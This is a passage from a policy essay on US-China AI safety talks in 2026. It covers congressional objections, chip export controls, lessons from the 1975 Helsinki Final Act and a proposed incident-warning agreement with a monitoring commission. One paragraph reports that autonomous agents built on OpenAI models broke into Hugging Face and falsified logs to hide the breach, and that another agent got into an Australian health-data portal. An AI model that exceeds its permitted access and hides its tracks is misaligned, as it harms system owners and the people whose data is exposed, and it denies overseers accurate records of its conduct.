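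A mutual pause would affect the American lead most, preserving it if both countries complied and shrinking it if China secretly continued. Trump has not agreed to a pause, so for now this part of the objection applies to the Democratic senators' proposal and not to his policy.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the competition limits the talks more than the reverse. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, and September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, adds that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as their reason for racing, although they seem to face the most pressure from one another. If she is right,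 talks with Beijing would do little to slow the companies, so refusing to hold them would do little to protect the American lead.

### Would talks flatter Beijing?

Critics have mostly made this charge against Trump's summits in general. After the Beijing meeting in May, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that he had given Xi "an opportunity to project strength" without any change in China's economic practices. Democratic Senators Bennet of Colorado and Coons of Delaware had complained after an earlier summit that Xi was "walking away emboldened" (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet, Coons Statement on President Trump's Concessions to President Xi*, 2025).

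The AI talks give China some status. When Bessent refers to two AI superpowers, he puts China on a level that no American ally shares. Yet the United States has had full diplomatic relations with Beijing since 1979, and discussing a computer accident concedes nothing about how the Communist Party governs. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, told Semafor that there must be "some baseline relationship" between the two most powerful countries, though he wanted to see the details before supporting the dialogue.

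A more specific worry is that American officials might say less about Chinese censorship to protect the talks. In August Representative Ro Khanna of California asked why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models, had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He cited press reports that linked the change to the office's lack of a permanent director (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). One public source of criticism therefore disappeared in the same months that the talks began, though this is not evidence of a concession to Beijing.

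### Would China keep its word?

Blumenthal told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". In a May 2026 letter to Bessent and four other officials, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked which AI policies the United States would want to adopt anyway for its own security, and should therefore raise with China "even if we knew they would cheat" (*Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) introduces the letter, and the quoted words appear in a copy of its closing questions).

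Banks's test separates the proposals quite well. The United States would want human commanders to control its own weapons whatever China did, so it loses little by promising that. It would also want to know about a runaway Chinese system, and would be no worse off than today if Beijing failed to notify it. A mutual pause fails the test because most of its value to Washington depends on China pausing too.

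Van Hollen and his colleagues recognised the problem and asked for "technological verification" of any agreed terms. They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached nuclear arms agreements with ways to check compliance. The comparison supports the aim but does not supply a method, which the senators were asking the two governments to work out.

The military understanding has no verification, and its limits are vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agreed with the principle but warned in VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. An army could keep an officer in the room and still act on whatever the software recommends, and a foreign government would find this very hard to detect.

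American compliance is uncertain too. VOA reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and had falsified logs to try to hide the breach. The Australian government later reported that an agent from OpenAI had got into one of its portals for health data. In such cases, the United States would have to give the warning. Triolo said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

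According to IANS, the senators noted that testing before release was voluntary in the United States, and that China reportedly required testing and registration for some uses of AI, though they did not know how consistently it applied the rules. On paper, then, Beijing may be better placed than Washington to make its companies report. Each country tends to see the other as the source of the danger, according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

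### Would Trump trade away chip controls or human rights?

The ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee welcomed the plan for talks in May but warned that "AI safety talks cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender." They accused Trump of approving chip sales to Chinese companies with ties to the military. Van Hollen and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, who both signed the warning, wanted a deal as well as strict controls, and four months later they signed the letter asking for a formal AI agreement.

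Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts took both positions on 23 September, when she signed Van Hollen's letter and joined Kim and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference to demand tighter controls. Schumer said that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history" and that Biden had also let technology go overseas. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports the exchange.

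Schumer had a real example in Trump's decision to suspend the "affiliates rule" until November 2026, which followed a summit in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. The rule extended export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on the American blacklist, which made it harder to evade controls through subsidiaries. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and several colleagues told the administration that it had received "very little" in return beyond a temporary truce in the trade war, MeriTalk reported. The suspension shows that Trump will bargain with chip controls, though he did so for a trade truce and not for cooperation on AI safety.

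On 16 November 2026, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those they rent in data centres abroad. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead and both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent's Treasury had helped to draft the latest restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent, the official most closely associated with the AI talks, was therefore also pressing for tighter controls, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China.

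The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, an older model. Nvidia said that H200 sales there brought in less than 1 percent of its data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. There is still a risk that Trump would grant a few licences to get a wider bargain. China wants to stop further restrictions, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. American and Chinese officials also discussed AI alongside their trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

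Human rights have had a much smaller place in the dispute. The Foreign Relations Democrats criticised Trump for failing to secure the release of Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper publisher, and Ezra Jin, a Chinese pastor. But they presented this as a failure of the summit as a whole, and Van Hollen's group did not include human rights among the subjects it wanted the AI talks to focus on. There is no public evidence that Trump offered silence on political prisoners in exchange for the dialogue. An incident channel does not require such silence, and supporters can reasonably say that other officials should raise those cases separately. Whether they do so depends on the administration's priorities, which the AI agreement does not settle.

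### Thin opposition and indirect polls

There is little organised opposition to the talks. Blumenthal and a few others doubt their value, but neither party has campaigned to stop them. Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong organisations have lobbied Congress for years about repression in China, but they have not been prominent in this argument. The Senate debate "doesn't cut cleanly along partisan lines", according to Semafor, and many of the people who most distrust Beijing have focused on chips.

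Party loyalty is probably one reason. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that Republican critics of China kept raising concerns about technology but mostly did not challenge Trump over his deals. Another reason is that opponents of the AI agreement have little text to attack, because the military understanding is unwritten and nobody has drafted the guardrails.

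Two surveys from 2025 are relevant to public opinion on the talks, though neither included a question about them. In July 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked 2,148 adults whether the United States should respond to China's rising power with friendly cooperation and engagement or actively work to limit the growth of that power. Fifty-three percent chose cooperation, up from 40 percent in 2024. The question did not mention AI, and someone who wants more trade with China may still not want to share safety research with it.

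In April and May 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults about AI rules in a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological competition. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. These answers suggest that most Americans would give up some speed for safety, but they don't show whether people would still do so if the bargain depended on a Chinese promise. Both surveys also predate the 2026 agreements.

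### What Congress has done

Congress does not appear to have voted on the talks or passed a law about them. The dialogue and the incident channel are based on statements by the two governments, so Trump did not need the Senate's consent. In May, Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee said they looked forward to "an administration briefing on the full scope" of the plan, and Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days on his wider questions about AI and security. Neither request shows that the administration consulted Congress before agreeing to talk, and it isn't publicly known how fully officials answered them.

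Members of Congress have legislated, or tried to, on subjects related to the talks. A bill by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, would require advanced chips to include a mechanism that reports their location, and would require exporters to tell the government if chips had been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March. Another bill, by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska with Schumer, Kim and the Republican Jim Risch, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in adversary countries. Roger Wicker, who chairs both the Armed Services Committee and the Helsinki Commission, agreed to put Cotton's bill into a large amendment to the annual defence bill, and Ricketts's bill was in the package too. But Roll Call reported in September that the defence bill was stuck until after the elections. Industry groups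 wrote to congressional leaders that Cotton's bill would damage American diplomacy by making foreign customers distrust American products.

A draft House spending bill for the State Department came closer to the subject of the dialogue. It would require the department to report within 180 days on China's progress in AI and to compare the two countries' approaches to "AI safety, ethical considerations, and security risks". According to the South China Morning Post's *US draft bill targets Beijing's AI rise*, the committee had never before included AI provisions about China in that bill. The report would help members judge what American officials could learn from the talks, but it would not give them a say in what those officials agree to.

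Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. WPXI expects them to try to pass AI safety laws, perhaps with help from sceptical Republicans, against a president who dislikes anything that might hinder the industry. Chip exports are also likely to remain a subject of hearings. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November over an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China, and senators questioned him soon afterwards. Beijing calls the spying accusation groundless. Democrats will be able to call similar hearings on the AI dialogue and ask Bessent under oath what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen.

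## Which lessons of 1975 carry over to AI agreements

Helsinki is one case, and Ford's troubles may have had more to do with Ford himself, or with the circumstances of 1975, than with agreements between rivals in general. Political scientists have looked for wider patterns, mostly by asking whether leaders with tough reputations lose less support at home when they make peace. Their usual example is Richard Nixon, a fervent anti-communist who went to China in 1972 and became more popular for it.

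### Whether hawks pay less for making peace

In April and May 2017 Mattes and Weeks (2018) described a fictional President Richards to a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Richards held office in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the two countries were at odds in the Arctic. For each respondent, the researchers randomly chose his party and whether he was known as a hawk or a dove. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled exercises in the Arctic, while the others read that he had changed nothing.

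In a survey experiment reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), conciliation toward China raised disapproval of the president by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk, compared with changing nothing. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, both kinds of president lost support, the dove more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support, but the dove still lost some. Mattes and Weeks give two reasons for the gap. Voters are more confident that an overture is wise when a hawk makes it, and they come to see the hawk as a moderate.

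The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the experiment is good evidence that reputation matters. It is a poor guide to how a real dispute would go, because the Richards in the story faced no election opponent and no newspaper editorials.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, did not run an experiment. They built a mathematical model of how the US Senate approves arms treaties and compared it with the history of four treaties. In the model, each politician values a level of military spending by the formula

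U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources the country spends on its forces, f is the rival's share, and g is the politician's hawkishness. The first term is what remains for other uses, and the second is the value of being strong relative to the rival.

In an invented example, the country spends 6 percent and its rival 4 percent, and a treaty would cut one point from each. For a hawk with g = 0.25, the present situation is worth 1.090. The treaty is worth 1.106 if the rival complies and 1.089 if it cheats, so the hawk signs only if he expects compliance. For a dove with g = 0.16, the present situation is worth 1.036 and a treaty on which the rival cheats is worth 1.039, so the dove would sign either way. Senators who know less than the president can therefore infer that he expects compliance if he is a hawk and signs, but not if he is a dove.

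A dove can overcome this by winning over a well-informed sceptic in Congress, whose support reassures the others. The sceptic usually wants something in return. Barack Obama promised billions of dollars to modernise the nuclear arsenal, as the Republican senator Jon Kyl had demanded, and the Senate approved Obama's New START treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26 in 2010.

The voting record fits this loosely. According to the paper's list, the Senate eventually approved all nine of the major arms agreements with Moscow that Republican presidents signed between 1972 and 2002, and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few cases, the difference is not statistically significant.

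Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, also considers the foreign leader. He argues that hawks have an advantage only where voters can remove them. A conciliatory dictator has no voters to convince, so he can act on his wishes, and foreign governments like dealing with him because he wants an agreement. Goldfien tests this on Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and on Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, who ended the rivalry between Israel and Egypt. Both cases succeeded, so they don't show how often such pairings fail.

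### Where Ford fits

As a Republican, Ford should have had some of the hawk's advantage. *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that a Republican president's party will support his agreements and that Democrats will be less inclined to attack them. But in 1975 Reagan attacked Ford from the right, and Henry Jackson, a Democrat, was harder on Moscow than many Republicans. Jackson was also the kind of specialist whose approval would have reassured other senators, but he told Ford not to go to Helsinki.

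Ford had inherited détente and kept its architect as Secretary of State, so voters had little reason to see him as a hawk who had reluctantly concluded that an agreement was safe. His concession also differed from President Richards's withdrawal of troops, since Ford's critics objected mainly to a ceremony and what it would seem to endorse. Reagan fits the theory much better, and the Senate approved his 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5.

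On AI, Donald Trump is in a political position closer to Reagan's than to Ford's. No prominent Republican is campaigning against his talks with China, and 17 Democratic senators have asked him to go further. But Kreps and colleagues warned in 2018, when writing about his plans for North Korea, that many Democratic voters might disapprove of a deal simply because it was his. A successor with a softer reputation might also face more opposition for continuing the same talks.

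Several writers have drawn on the Cold War for lessons about AI, mainly from its arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how states might check compliance, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on the START treaties, which allowed short-notice inspections. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, shares a term with the Final Act, which used "confidence-building measures" for advance notice of military manoeuvres. The word "détente" has also returned, for example in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), on relations after the November summit. The lessons below about opposition at home are inferences from Ford's experience, and nobody has tested them on an AI agreement.

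### Explain an agreement before the summit

Most Americans never read the Final Act, and its critics were the first to describe it to them. The administration later had to explain it to people who had already heard it compared to Yalta. If the administration had published the main terms and the reasons for them in the winter of 1974–75, it would also have learned which sentences worried people while negotiators could still change them.

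The White House did not explain which incidents the AI channel would cover, which left room for suspicions about technology theft, such as Senator Richard Blumenthal's. One page would be enough to explain who may call whom and what they will and will not discuss.

Explaining an agreement does not guarantee support for it. The West German Christian Democrats had followed the Geneva talks closely and still voted against signing. Openness would also have been awkward for Kissinger, because he had given Moscow private assurances. Negotiators need some secrecy, and Xi Jinping might find it harder to accept terms that Washington had already announced. A government can avoid this problem by publishing its aims and limits early and keeping the bargaining private.

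### Say what is not conceded in the same words everywhere

Reporters noticed when Ford left his assurance about the Baltic states out of his departure speech. If a president gives an assurance to worried voters but not in front of a rival government, that government may reasonably conclude that he will not insist on it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already described the November understanding on military AI in both broad and narrow terms, and AsiaOne summarised it as meaning that humans should "always" be involved. A single written description, one sentence long and used by the president and every department, would prevent these inconsistencies.

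An American disclaimer would not reassure critics whose objections it did not address, like the Hungarian and Polish émigrés of 1975. Someone speaking under pressure can also misstate it, as Ford did in the debate of October 1976. And China could respond with its own account of what the two presidents had agreed, as the State Department had feared Moscow would.

### Meet critics early

By the time Ford met the ethnic leaders in July 1975, the negotiators had finished the text, so he could reassure his guests but not act on their advice. In February, when changes were still possible, his staff had tried to keep foreign policy out of his meeting with Baltic Americans.

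The work of Kreps and colleagues suggests another reason to start early: a sceptic's approval persuades others only if he knows the details and could have refused. For AI talks, the useful sceptics are those who care most about keeping the American lead, such as Senators Jim Banks and Tom Cotton, and Democrats who distrust Beijing, such as Blumenthal. Banks has already asked which policies would be worth adopting even if China cheated, and officials could begin by answering him.

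Such critics may want stricter chip controls in return for their support. Those controls could draw stronger objections from the rival than the equivalent concession, higher defence spending, did in arms control. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama offered the Senate such increases. China threatened countermeasures over the chip restrictions of November 2026, although it did not call off the summit.

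Some critics will oppose any agreement. Solzhenitsyn, for example, set conditions for trusting Moscow that the Soviet Union could have met only by becoming a different kind of state. Meeting such critics can show respect and reveal the strongest objections, but an administration shouldn't count on changing their minds.

### Give the legislature a monitoring role

The Helsinki Commission gave opponents and supporters of the Final Act something to work on together, but Congress did not create it until ten months after the signing. If Ford had proposed something like it in the spring of 1975, he would have had an answer to the complaint that nobody would hold Moscow to its promises.

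A monitoring body needs good evidence to work well, and the Commission depended on people in the East who took great risks to supply it. A president also has to accept that such a body may publicly contradict his administration, as the Commission did in November 1976.

### A non-binding agreement leaves consent unsettled

Because the Final Act did not need the Senate's approval, Ford had no vote there to win or lose, and Republicans were still arguing about his signature at their convention a year later.

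Kreps and colleagues describe the same risk in Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. Obama chose a form that avoided ratification, so the agreement lacked bipartisan support, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Polarisation makes avoiding ratification more tempting, because a president has to offer the other party more for its votes.

Submitting an agreement to the Senate as a treaty also has risks. Carter signed the SALT II treaty in 1979 and withdrew it from the Senate the next year. Ford signed the treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1990. AI developers would replace their models many times in fourteen years. The Final Act, by contrast, was non-binding and outlasted a change of president, because Carter had criticised Ford for using it too little. A president who wants a quick, non-binding agreement could still ask both chambers of Congress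 for a resolution of support. The resolution might fail, but the vote would show the president how much support the agreement had.

### An incident agreement with China

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying that the channel will let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Suppose the two governments turned this into a short written agreement without legal force. Each would promise to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed or run on its territory had caused serious harm in the other country, or was about to. Each warning would identify the affected networks, explain how to stop the system and name an official who could answer questions.

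The Final Act's rule on military manoeuvres is a good model because it specified how many troops made a notice necessary, when the notice was due and what it had to contain, so a missing notice was easy to recognise. An AI agreement would need a similarly clear threshold, such as the loss of service at a hospital or water utility. The American and Chinese governments have a common interest here. Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, quote James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

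Critics would probably object that Washington would report its accidents and Beijing would hide its own. They might add that notices would reveal what American models can do and which networks are weak, or that a government could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Companies would worry that a notice would count as an admission in a lawsuit. People who remember earlier bargains over chips would suspect that another was coming.

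Written disclaimers could deal with several of these objections:

- The agreement does not change any export control.
- It does not oblige anyone to hand over a model's code, its weights (the numbers it has learned in training) or the results of its tests.
- A notice does not admit legal responsibility and does not excuse a deliberate attack.
- Each government remains free to criticise the other, including over censorship and political prisoners.

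Beijing might well refuse to sign the first of these. The president could then state it in a letter to Congress on the day of signing, and all officials would use the same wording afterwards. The list would have to be complete, because critics would ask about anything missing, as Representative Edward Derwinski did about the Baltic states in 1975.

A commission modelled on the one created by the 1976 law could at least look for gaps in China's accident reporting, which a disclaimer cannot reveal. Like the original, it would have six senators, six representatives and three officials. The officials could come from the Treasury, because Bessent leads the talks; Commerce, because it tests models and controls chip exports; and Homeland Security, because it helps protect civilian networks.

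Under the old law's party balance, Democrats would hold eight of the fifteen seats from January, giving them a majority on a body that monitors a Republican president. An equal split would be better. A finding that the channel works will persuade more people if a Republican who distrusts China has signed it, and a finding that the White House failed to send a notice will be harder to dismiss if both parties support it.

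Twice a year the president would list every notice sent or received, including when each government learned of the incident, when it gave warning and what reply it got. The commission would compare this list with incidents that hospitals, security firms and researchers had reported independently. If a serious incident had spread from one country to another without a notice, the commission would ask why, whichever country it came from.

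A commission monitoring an AI agreement should publish less than the Helsinki Commission did. Publicity suited human rights cases because it embarrassed governments that had broken their promises. Publishing each AI notice would embarrass a government for sending notices as it had promised, and it might stop sending them. The commission's public reports could give the number of notices and any delays, leaving the details to members with security clearances.

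The commission would need the power to subpoena American companies and departments, as its predecessor had, though it could not enforce a subpoena against a laboratory in Shenzhen. It would also need engineers on its staff and a safe way for company employees to report incidents their employers had concealed. If the commission only gathered information, Congress could probably appoint most of its members, for the reasons the Justice Department gave in 1976.

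Passing the law would be harder now than it was then. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans. The roundup also reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee on AI, lost his bid to lead the Senate Democrats.

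### What is different now

Official statements could protect much of what Baltic Americans feared losing in 1975, because recognition depends largely on what governments say they intend. They can't protect a technical lead in the same way, because if an American official reveals how a laboratory trains its models, no later statement can take the knowledge back. Disclaimers therefore matter less for AI than they did at Helsinki, and rules about what officials may disclose matter more. Brookings recommends that technical experts from both governments meet regularly, and that they postpone discussing red lines and limits on releasing models until they have built some trust. That approach keeps early promises small, but it sends the people with the most technical knowledge to the meetings.

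The critics are also different, since diaspora organisations have not taken up the AI talks as Baltic, Polish and Ukrainian ones took up Helsinki. A president therefore has fewer obvious people to invite to the Cabinet Room, but AI may concern more voters than Helsinki did. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That concern could help an agreement on safety or hurt one that seemed to favour the industry.

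Companies had little at stake in the clauses that caused the trouble in 1975. In AI, they own most of the systems, hold most of the evidence and earn money from sales that Congress wants to restrict. They also have considerable influence. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November and returned to the post eleven days later, after Trump lobbied the company's board. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that when Washington tried to pull American firms out of China, they mostly rerouted their business because leaving was against their interests. An agreement between governments could fail in the same way if companies on either side found it cheaper to evade it than to comply.

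AI development is also harder to observe than repression was. When the Soviet authorities imprisoned Yuri Orlov, his arrest was itself evidence, and his colleagues could tell foreign reporters about it. A training run in a data centre has no such witnesses outside the company. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that inspectors would have to cover companies as well as governments while protecting sensitive information, as arms inspectors also had to. It concluded in 2023 that states would be less willing to pay for costly checks on AI, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. Incidents are easier to check than training because the victims usually notice something, which favours starting with an incident agreement rather than a mutual pause.

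### When opposition should stop an agreement

Critics of an agreement should sometimes win. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, legislators sometimes cannot tell whether a dovish president has made a safe deal, and the one expert they trust will not endorse it. If they always approved in this situation, such a president could bring them unsafe deals too. They therefore have to reject some proposals, including a few good ones, to discourage bad ones. A government that could silence its critics would lose this protection against unsafe deals.

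A trade of chips for safety promises is the clearest candidate for rejection. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should refuse, as it did in 2024, to ease controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures. In Geneva that year, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. If Beijing later neglected its promises, Washington might take years to find out and could not recover the chips it had already shipped. Congress would be right to block that exchange even if the president had explained it well and met every critic.

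Ford gave up no territory, weapons or legal claim by signing the Final Act, though to its opponents it looked rather like a concession made in return for promises. Those promises turned out to be useful to people in the East. If Jackson and Reagan had kept Ford at home, they would have prevented a small symbolic loss and possibly the later benefit too. Before opposing an AI agreement, a legislator could ask what the United States would hand over that it could not take back, and whether anyone could tell if China had kept its side. In an exchange of warnings, the United States would hand over little that it could not take back, and it could partly check whether China had kept its side. If it sold advanced chips in return for safety promises, it could not take back the chips or tell whether China had kept the promises.
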